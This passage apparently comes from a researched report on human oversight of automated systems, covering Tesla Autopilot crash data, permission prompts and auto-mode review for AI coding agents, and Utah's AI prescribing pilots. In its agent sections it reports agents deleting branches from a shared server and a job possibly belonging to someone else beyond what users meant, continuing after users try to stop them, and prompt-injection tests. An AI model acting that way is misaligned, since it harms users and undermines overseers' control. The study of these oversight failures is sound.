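The recordings can't give a catch rate because they include only drivers who took over. The sample is also unusual because it came from cars fitted with openpilot, an add-on system that some owners use to drive the car and others only to record it.

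### The Autopilot investigation

Crash records have the opposite gap, because they omit the hazards that drivers caught. The largest set covers Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines cruise control with automatic steering.

AgriNews (2023) begins its account with a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, when a Tesla drove under a lorry crossing its path. NHTSA closed its first investigation without seeking a recall, though it criticised Tesla's marketing. Tesla checked drivers' attention by measuring whether they had their hands on the wheel, which some drivers found easy to get around. After more Teslas hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, NHTSA opened a new investigation in 2021.

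The agency closed that investigation in April 2024, after reviewing 956 crashes. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sets aside 489 of them because the data were inadequate, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use, or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The other 467 fell into three groups:

- 211 in which the front of the Tesla hit something and an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe
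- 145 in which the car left a slippery road
- 111 in which the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering by accident.

The 211 frontal crashes included 13 fatal ones, in which 14 people died. For 109 of them, investigators had enough data to work out how long the hazard would have been visible, as NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
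|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 (17%) |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 (37%) |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 (39%) |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 (7%) |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. A driver who starts braking within three seconds can usually stop from motorway speed in that time. In the eight fastest cases, even an alert driver might only have softened the impact, so the 211 crashes the agency counted were not necessarily all avoidable.

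Few of the drivers used the time they had. In 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Like the students who opened every reading but missed the error, these drivers had passed a formal test of supervision, Tesla's attention checks, without supervising effectively.

Deciding when to brake for a visible hazard is also harder with Autopilot on than in manual driving. Someone driving manually knows that the car won't slow down by itself, but a driver supervising Autopilot may see a lorry and wait for the car to brake, because it usually does. By the time it is clear that the car won't brake, much of the five seconds has gone. The crash data don't show which drivers were waiting for the car to brake and which weren't looking.

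The 111 crashes after accidental disengagement involve another kind of misunderstanding. If a driver turned the wheel hard enough, the automatic steering switched off but the cruise control stayed on. The car kept its speed, so the driver might not realise that nobody was steering. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA analysed in detail, 43 happened within five seconds of the steering switching off.

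### The recall and its results

Tesla agreed in December 2023 to recall all 2,031,220 affected cars in the United States. The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

- an optional setting that turns off the cruise control along with the steering, so the car slows noticeably after an accidental override
- stricter attention checks near traffic lights and stop signs away from highways
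- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings
- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models.

The day it closed the investigation, NHTSA opened another to find out whether the remedy worked. In preliminary findings from May 2024, it reported 20 crashes in updated cars, including crashes from all three groups. When testers covered the cabin camera, they found no difference between the old and new software in when the warnings began. The setting meant to prevent confusion about the steering was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving.

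Twenty crashes can't show whether the crash rate fell, because the letter doesn't give the distance updated cars had travelled. The agency asked Tesla for those figures. The camera test also provides little evidence about drivers who leave the camera uncovered.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated the software in 2,007,492 of the recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This is a very high completion rate for a recall, but it doesn't measure whether drivers are attentive.

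### Regulators and courts since the recall

Regulators have turned much of their attention to FSD, which attempts far more of the driving than Autopilot. NHTSA's December 2025 letter came from an investigation into manoeuvres that may have broken traffic laws. By March 2026, the agency had moved a review of FSD covering about 3.2 million cars to the engineering-analysis stage, according to Board Stewardship's *US Regulator NHTSA Rejects Recall Petition Covering Tesla Vehicles, Continues FSD Probe*.

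In December 2025, a California judge ruled that Tesla had marketed Autopilot deceptively. NHTSA had already objected that the name suggests the driver is not in control, while other manufacturers prefer words such as "assist". A name can affect how drivers supervise the car if it leads them to think they have less to do.

Drivers can still face criminal charges, and their power to override the car protects people only if they use it correctly. Global News' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026) reports that prosecutors in Texas charged a Tesla driver in July 2026 after his car hit a house and killed a woman. Federal investigators found that he had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

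That case also shows why the automation shouldn't be blamed for every crash in which it was on. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash in New Jersey, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports others from federal filings. Important details in the public records are redacted, so outsiders can't judge whether the car erred, how long the driver had to respond, or whether the driver made matters worse.

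### Cameras and limits on use

The Autopilot findings are evidence against a particular design more than against Level 2 in general. NHTSA compared Tesla with other manufacturers and called it an "industry outlier" for combining weak attention checks with few restrictions on use. Autopilot also resisted the driver's steering and switched automatic steering off if the driver persisted. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer briefly and then resumed, so drivers could stay involved without losing the assistance.

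A camera that watches the driver is a better check than a sensor in the steering wheel, because it can detect someone who is holding the wheel but looking at a phone. It misses drivers who are looking at the road but thinking about something else, though it may still prevent the worst cases, such as a driver who looks away for the whole ten seconds that a hazard is visible.

Limiting where the system works removes some hazards. The 2016 crash in Florida and a fatal one in Virginia in 2023 both involved lorries crossing the Tesla's path, which is much less likely on a motorway with no junctions. Drivers could also turn on Autopilot on other roads, and the recall tightened the attention checks there without restricting the system to motorways.

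Level 3 systems have had the tightest limits. Honda leased a small number of Level 3 cars in Japan in 2021. Mercedes-Benz put a system on sale in Germany the next year, but it at first worked only in heavy motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. At that speed, a car travels 83 metres during a five-second takeover, compared with 150 metres at 108 km/h. Few Level 3 cars reached the roads in the following years, and Vasta and Biondi found only one road experiment that compared Level 3 with manual driving. The evidence on the safety of Level 3 takeovers therefore comes largely from simulator studies.

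### Do the crash rates favour supervised cars?

Tesla says they do. Its executives have claimed that a car using FSD is ten times safer than one driven by a person, and Elon Musk, its chief executive, has shown a chart claiming 85% fewer crashes. In a June 2026 letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), two US senators drew on a Reuters investigation to list problems with the figures:

- Tesla counted its own crashes only if an airbag deployed, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, which include many milder ones.
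- It compared its fairly new cars with all cars on American roads, which are older on average and lack some modern safety features.
- It counted a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds.
- Its data come from the cars' own transmissions, which can fail in a severe crash.

The first problem could be large. NHTSA found that airbags deploy in 18% of crashes reported to the police. If we counted only airbag crashes for one fleet and every police-reported crash for an equally safe one, the first would look more than five times safer. Tesla's comparison was less lopsided, because crashes in which a vehicle is towed are only some of those reported to the police.

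The five-second window probably matters less, though it isn't trivial. NHTSA studied in detail 55 Autopilot crashes that followed accidental overrides, and 12 of them did not happen within five seconds. If FSD crashes follow a similar pattern, the window would exclude about a fifth of such crashes from Tesla's count.

These flaws don't show that FSD is more dangerous than manual driving. If the car makes few enough mistakes, FSD could be safer even with an inattentive supervisor, as the computer aid in the life-support experiment was. The senators want manufacturers to disclose mileage, road type and crash severity, which would allow a fairer comparison. But even an accurate crash rate would not show what share of the car's mistakes the driver catches.

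## AI agents that ask for permission

An AI agent is a program built around an AI model, with tools that let it act, for example by running code, searching the web or sending messages. Many agents ask for permission before they act and wait as long as the user needs, which a car at motorway speed can't do for each turn of the wheel. Waiting for the user removes the time pressure that drivers face in a takeover, but the user still has to notice that something is wrong.

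### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the user's role:

| Level | User's role | Who plans | How the user controls the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user | Does the work and calls on the agent for help |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both | Edits the plan, shares out the work and can take over at any time |
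| 3 | Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Comments on the plan and the work, and can pause the agent |
| 4 | Approver | The agent | Responds when the agent is stuck, needs a password or wants to do something consequential |
| 5 | Observer | The agent | Reads a log and can press an emergency off-switch |

Their example is an agent that researches and writes a report. At Level 3, the agent might ask what kind of report the user wants. At Level 4, it picks a format and asks the user to confirm it. The Level 4 agent also displays its plan but doesn't wait for comments. A Level 4 approver therefore controls only the actions that trigger a request.

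A coding agent that asks before every command is harder to assign to a level. Its user is an approver, which suggests Level 4, but Feng and colleagues also say that an agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. A developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step, or let a simple one run unattended on a narrow job. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that such descriptions of the user's role leave out how much mental work each role demands. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, similarly separate competence from authority, since a weak model can hold broad credentials. They also warn against treating "an available takeover button as proof of effective control".

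Usage data give some support to the claim that autonomy is a design choice. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or the user interrupts. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. The growth was steady and didn't jump with each new model, so better models probably don't fully explain it.

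### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. The developer would submit the agent with an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent never exceeds that level. The body would then run its own tests. A new tool or setting would require a new certificate, because either can change what the agent does without asking permission.

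In the proposed test, the agent first works alone. If it fails, a user starts to approve and refuse its actions, then adds feedback and further help until the agent reaches a set success rate. The help it needed determines its autonomy level. The test fits poorly with the claim that autonomy is separate from capability. An incompetent agent that doesn't have to ask for approval would need a lot of help to pass, so it could receive a low level even though nothing would stop it from acting alone. A more useful test for oversight would measure whether the agent can act without the required approval.

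Even a good certificate would show only that the agent asks for permission. Feng and colleagues leave open how to avoid "meaningless rubber stamping" by approvers, and how to stop an agent with its own goals from exploiting it.

### From the plan to the command

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work on a program's code, and programmers often keep one copy on their own computer and another on a shared server. The agent listed the branches on the server, built a search pattern to pick out the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

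Suppose the agent had first presented a plan, and then asked permission for each command:

| Stage | What the user sees | What the user could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | "List the branches, delete the old ones, report the result" | A wrong goal or a missing step |
| First command | A request to list the branches | Very little, since listing is harmless |
| Second command | A request to delete certain branches from the server | The wrong location or the wrong branches |
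| Report | A list of deleted branches | The same errors, after the damage |

Even a careful user can't find the mistake by studying this plan, because the agent makes it after the user approves the plan. "Delete the old ones" could mean `git branch -D old-login`, which deletes a branch from the user's computer, or `git push origin --delete old-login`, which deletes it from the server, and the agent chooses between them only after approval. The catch rate of plan approval is therefore zero for this kind of error. Similarly, studying a surgical plan can't reveal a registration error that happens later.

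A more detailed plan would help only to a limited extent, because the agent can't name the branches it will delete until it has listed them, and in longer tasks each command depends on the results of earlier ones. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, therefore argue that systems should decide permission each time an agent uses a tool, instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start. The system then has to judge whether the action falls within what the person delegated, since an agent's password may allow far more than the user had in mind.

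The user also needs to know enough to judge the command. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else. A user who saw a familiar-looking name in the prompt might well have approved the deletion.

### How users answer the prompts

Checking every command is a lot of work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that permission prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Users approve 97% of these prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

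Anthropic infers from the approval rate that many users approve prompts by reflex. It may be right, but the rate doesn't prove it. If dangerous commands are rare, users who catch all of them and users who catch none can both approve 97% of prompts. The figure for plans is ambiguous too. It suggests that people pay more attention to plans, but they may reject a sound plan because they have changed their minds about what they want.

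Users' settings are more revealing, because they determine whether a prompt appears at all. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's earlier data, users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each action.

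This is plausible, but part of it has a more mundane explanation. Users who approve each step can redirect the agent when it asks for permission, while those who have turned the prompts off have to interrupt it. Many interruptions also have nothing to do with errors. In Anthropic's sample, users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%. If the 32% also holds for experienced users, they interrupt to correct or inform the agent in about 3% of turns, though nobody knows how many errors they miss.

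### One dangerous command among many safe ones

To measure how often people catch a dangerous command, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not what for. Approving the command did no damage, because only the text had changed.

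Only 143 testers refused, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, in which software reviews the agent's actions in the user's place, and it blocked 89% of them. Anthropic's figures for the overlap between the two allow a full comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
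| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, where human review was most needed.

The catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is good evidence of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. However, testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed in other ways from those who had seen only a few.

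The 13.6% figure warrants some caution. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had little to lose. Anthropic doesn't report how many safe commands the testers refused, and it sells the product that did better. On the other hand, the test commands were clearly dangerous, while a real mistake may look like an ordinary deletion. Even if programmers working on their own projects did three times as well, they would still miss more than half of the dangerous commands.

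In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps won't keep them safe, but points out that auto mode still let 11% of the commands through.

### Editing a plan before the agent runs it

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people do better when they can change an agent's plan as well as approve it. The 248 participants worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. Some could check each action as the agent carried out the plan, then approve, comment on or replace it. Others could do both, and the rest could do neither.

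The plans are hard to judge partly because a flawed step can make sense to a person. The agent turned each main step into exactly one action, so it might carry out only half of a step such as "buy euros and sell dollars". The tutorial explained this rule, but users of ordinary products rarely know so much about how an agent turns its plan into actions.

Participants' involvement helped repair flawed plans and fix errors during execution. But it did not make them better at judging which plans and results to trust, and He and colleagues suggest that plausible wording misled the participants. Involvement also took mental effort and lowered their confidence in their decisions, and on some tasks their edits made the plan worse.

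The three tasks with flawed plans were also the three that people considered risky, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a flawed plan from that of a risky task. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, which is now very old. Today's agents make fewer crude planning errors, though the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Code that passes its tests

People can also review an agent's work after it has finished. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic tests. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions.

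Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent nearly twice as long on the tasks where they succeeded (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), although some of that time presumably went on repairing the code.

The catch rate varied with the defect, from 8% on one task to 75% on another. It was 17% among beginners in the programming language and 57% among advanced programmers, but experience with AI agents made no clear difference. A person who can't do the work is therefore a poor choice to check it, even if they use agents every day.

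Participants improved from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions turned out. Seeing a failure may also have made them more attentive, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the difference may be partly chance. In the life-support experiment, by contrast, the benefit of one early failure lasted the whole session.

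A better display can reduce the effort of checking an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three studies of an agent that operates a computer. With a long display of every step, participants missed small errors that had a large effect on the result. A redesigned display reduced the time they spent finding errors, but this doesn't show that they found more of them. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments of this kind use artificial checking tasks, and that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in their own work.

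### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Users have to do their own work while checking the agent's. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so users take shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. As in Bainbridge's irony, they also lose practice at the work they have to judge.

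AI agents that ask for permission also pose a danger that Bainbridge's process plants did not. Developers may use people's approvals to train the next version of an agent. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careless approval even more likely.

The evidence for these claims is uneven. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue within a session. Lasting loss of skill is less certain. Mitchell and colleagues rely partly on users' own reports and on research into other uses of AI, including a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That finding doesn't show that people who use AI catch fewer errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people who often delegated work to agents did no worse than others, but the study was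 too small to rule out a moderate effect. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, which Mitchell and colleagues call "potential".

Their remedies ask something of both the companies that build agents and the organisations that use them:

- Users record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation.
- The agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as one batch, so that the user can judge related changes together.
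- Software checks whatever doesn't need human judgement.
- Employers plant known errors, and respond to missed ones with a break, a change of task or more training.
- Reviewers take breaks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
- The person who reviews a piece of work is not the one who benefits from its approval.

Planting errors would let employers measure how often employees catch them, but Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is also a form of workplace surveillance, and that employees may learn to score well instead of checking carefully. They also cite evidence that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on AI.

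Mitchell and colleagues answer three opposing views, one of which is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. The improvement in *Looks Fine to Me* suggests that people can adapt when someone shows them how their work turned out, but ordinary users may never learn which errors they approved.

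Mitchell and colleagues accept that better explanations and logs are necessary but dispute the view that they will solve the problem, because a tired person may not read them and a wrong explanation can mislead. The students who opened every reading and still accepted a false diagnosis are evidence for this argument.

The last objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people intend, won't need supervision. They reply that this depends on advances nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training AI on human preferences relies on the same fallible judgements. They don't address the objection that software might check an agent better than a person can, which Anthropic claimed the same month.

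### Letting software do the approving

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most plans in August 2026. Reading files and editing code within the project need no review. A second AI model reviews riskier actions before they happen. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If the second model blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer approach or asks the user.

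The reviewer would probably block the deletion of the shared branches, because "clean up old branches" doesn't clearly authorise it. But the reviewer fails most often when judging what a user has authorised. In a test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users wanted, it missed 17%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. In a separate test on 10,000 ordinary actions, it wrongly blocked only 0.4%.

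Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of these, 6.3% of those with manual approval involved serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison also leaves out how often sessions in each mode were flagged.

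Another danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. In tests by the company Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in auto mode. If the attacks were independent, this would put the success rate below about 0.4%. But they consisted of 72 scenarios tried ten times each, and 72 independent failed attacks would only put it below about 4%. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and doubts that any reviewer could spot a malicious package that looks like a routine part of running software tests.

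Even in auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. The user then has to judge the cases the software could not settle, after a long stretch without practice. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

### Fewer approvals for reliable agents

In May 2026, Singapore hosted a meeting of AI developers, academics and government safety institutes. The resulting guidance proposes that developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, and that organisations match the remaining checks to how risky and reversible each action is. A framework from Singapore's government suggests requiring approval for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has ruled off-limits.

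Mitchell and colleagues also want to save approvals for decisions that need human judgement, even though a user who approves less also practises less. Their main disagreement with the Singapore guidance is about reliability. Under the guidance, a good record justifies lighter supervision, while Mitchell and colleagues expect a reliable agent to leave its supervisor less able to catch the errors that remain.

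Establishing an agent's reliability takes a long record. For example, showing that it wrongly deletes something less than once in 1,000 deletions takes about 3,000 deletions without an error. The record should include every action the agent proposed, even those the user refused. Otherwise, errors the user caught won't count against the agent. A new model may behave differently, so its developer would have to start counting again.

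Agents could ask for permission far less often if they asked only before irreversible actions. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents running on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, or about 8 in every 1,000. However, some reversible actions are still serious, and the 0.8% is an estimate by an AI model that lacked full information about what the agents were connected to.

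Showing fewer prompts probably won't be enough, because Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before much fatigue had set in. The remaining prompts would also have to be harder to approve by reflex. For instance, before deleting branches, an agent could state that they are on the shared server, show who last worked on each one, and lock the approval button for a few seconds. No experiment has yet tested this combination on coding agents.

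### Watching and interrupting

Anthropic argues that effective oversight means "being in a position to intervene when it matters", rather than approving every action. This approach suits slow mistakes, such as an agent spending ten minutes rewriting the wrong file, but not a deletion that takes less than a second. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists two ways interruption fails. The user may regain control only after the consequential action, and the agent may carry on after the user has tried to stop it.

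People also have to be watching an agent to interrupt it. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked. That is sensible during a 45-minute run if the agent is good, but it leaves nobody watching the agent.

Agents can make up for some of this by stopping themselves. Claude Code stops to ask a question over twice as often on the hardest tasks as on the simplest, and on hard tasks it stops itself more often than users interrupt it. These questions work even if the user isn't watching, but the agent asks only when it detects that it is unsure. An agent that was sure "old branches" meant the ones on the server would delete them without asking.

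Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm. If an agent can't delete anything from the shared server, the user doesn't have to spot a command that would do so by mistake. Anthropic's engineers found that such restrictions take a lot of maintenance, because each new ability needs its own settings and many tasks need network access. But someone can choose the restrictions calmly before the work begins, and they remain just as effective after fifty prompts.

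## Rules that set supervision: Utah's AI prescribing pilots and the EU AI Act

Users mostly decide how closely to supervise a coding agent, but governments set the rules for some other uses of AI. Utah lets companies test AI systems that prescribe drugs, and requires doctors to review every prescription at first but only a sample later. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI for as long as the system is in use.

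### Utah's staged pilots

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, if the agency that regulates the field agrees. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with Doctronic, whose AI renews prescriptions that a doctor has already written. The patient photographs the label or bottle and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent illnesses. The AI then approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply, or passes the case to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

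Nolla Health's pilot, announced in October 2026, goes further because its app diagnoses acne and issues the initial prescription. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), the user fills in a questionnaire, scans their face from five angles, and receives a treatment plan within about 15 minutes. A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric prescriptions.

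All three pilots loosen supervision in the same order:

| Pilot | Doctors approve each prescription first | Doctors review every case afterwards | Doctors review a sample afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Ongoing sampling |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients (two doctors each) | Up to 500 patients, at least weekly | 10% each month |

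The table takes Doctronic's phases from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. Accounts of Nolla's stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one doctor in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. The table follows the company's announcement, which instead gives two doctors, weekly reviews and a monthly sample. The state's description supports those three details.

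A company must do more than reach the required number of patients to move to the next stage. Nolla also needs 95% agreement between the AI and the doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Legion needs more than 98% agreement in its first stage and 99% in its second, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Nolla's lower threshold is defensible, since two good doctors may choose different acne creams for the same patient. Doctronic's agreement lists the rates that the company must measure, including agreement with doctors, but sets no thresholds for them.

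Utah has since tightened Doctronic's terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before the AI can renew prescriptions in that group without prior approval. Doctronic's list has about 190 drugs, so 250 renewals in total would average little more than one per drug. A clean record made up mostly of blood-pressure tablets would have given the state very little evidence about blood thinners.

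### When review comes after the prescription

While a doctor has to approve each prescription, the doctor can stop a wrong one before the patient gets the drug. Once the review comes later, the prescription has already gone to the pharmacy and the patient may have started the treatment. A doctor who notices an error can then only limit the harm, by calling the patient and cancelling further supplies. This change moves the AI from level 5 to level 7 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale.

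How much that helps depends on the delay. With weekly reviews, an acne patient might use the wrong cream for about a week, which would usually irritate the skin. In Doctronic's final phase, a patient could finish a wrong 30-day supply before the monthly review. If doctors sample 10% of renewals, they will miss about nine in ten of the wrong ones unless somebody complains.

Later review does have advantages. Patients don't have to wait for a doctor, so the doctor can review without hurrying. The reviewer may also know about side effects that nobody could have seen beforehand.

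A pharmacist still handles each prescription before the patient gets the drug. Doctronic's renewals are labeled as AI-generated, and the pharmacist can refer any of them to a doctor. The pharmacist could catch a dangerous combination of drugs, but may not know about a symptom the AI failed to ask about.

Every prescription also carries a doctor's name, but in the later stages that doctor may never have seen the case, so the name doesn't guarantee supervision. Under Doctronic's agreement, Utah won't discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals if the doctor has not dealt directly with the patient.

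### A short list of drugs

The best protection after approval ends is the list of drugs the AI may prescribe. Nolla's AI can choose only low-risk skin treatments, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid. It can't prescribe pills, including isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug that can cause birth defects. The app also has "hard stops", rules that make it refuse patients or refer them to a doctor if they are under 18, are pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

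A hard stop works only if the software has the right information. If a patient doesn't know she is pregnant, the AI won't catch it, and a doctor reading the same questionnaire probably won't either. But she still can't get isotretinoin from the AI, because it isn't on the list of drugs the AI can prescribe. That limit makes the AI safer whether or not anyone is paying attention, just as a coding agent is safer without access to the shared server.

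Doctronic's list is much longer and riskier. It excludes controlled substances but includes blood thinners such as apixaban, which could cause serious bleeding if wrongly renewed. The state has since removed flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. Doctronic's AI renews only drugs that a doctor has already chosen, so it can make fewer kinds of mistakes than one might expect from such a long list. But a drug that was safe for a patient last year may not be safe after a new diagnosis.

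Liability gives the companies a reason to be careful. Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of use. Federal law may impose further limits. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises the question of whether the app is a medical device that needs FDA review, which a state can't waive.

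### What each stage can prove

Suppose a stage ends without the doctors finding a single serious error. By the calculation for runs without failures, this puts an upper limit on the AI's error rate, but the limit depends on how many errors the doctors would have caught:

| Cases with no error found | Upper bound if doctors catch every error | Upper bound if doctors catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 5.9% |
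| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.6% |

Nolla's first stage could therefore end with no serious errors found even if about 3 in every 100 prescriptions were seriously wrong, or 6 in 100 if the doctors miss half the errors. If two doctors each independently catch half the errors, together they catch 75%, and the second figure falls to about 4 in 100. The second doctor helps less if both tend to miss the same errors, which is likely when they read the same questionnaire and look at the same photographs.

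The second stage has more cases but only one doctor per case. If that doctor catches half the errors, 500 cases with no errors found put an upper bound of 1.2% on the error rate. That is strong enough evidence for an acne cream, where a mistake is usually mild and reversible, but not for a blood thinner, where 12 serious errors in 1,000 prescriptions would be far too many.

With 95% agreement over 100 cases, the company could advance even though doctors objected to five prescriptions. The true rate of disagreement could then be as high as about 10%. Doctors may also object to a good prescription or approve a bad one, so 95% agreement does not mean that 95% of the prescriptions are right.

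The state also requires that the AI miss no hard stops. This is a good rule, but most patients won't test it. If only 10 of the first 100 patients have a condition that should stop the app, the AI could catch all 10 and still have a true miss rate as high as 26%. Testers could get better evidence by submitting several hundred invented patients who should all trigger a hard stop.

Sampling produces evidence more slowly. If Nolla issues 200 prescriptions a month, a 10% sample contains 20, and 20 clean cases give a bound of 14%. After ten such months the bound falls to 1.5%, provided the AI and its patients have not changed.

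These calculations are of little use without an estimate of how many errors the doctors catch. The state plans to have outside firms review the AI's decisions and test its safeguards, but neither measure tests the doctors. The researchers could test them by planting some faulty prescriptions among the real ones, and in the first stage they could make sure that no planted prescription reached a pharmacy.

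### The first results on renewals

In May 2026, Doctronic published results from the first five months of its Utah pilot. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When a doctor asked for more information instead of approving, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two considered renewal appropriate.

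For every 1,000 requests, this means roughly:

- 720 recommendations to renew, of which the first doctor withheld approval from 65
- about 22 recommendations that neither doctor approved
- 280 requests that the AI did not approve, including 87 where a doctor thought it was too cautious.

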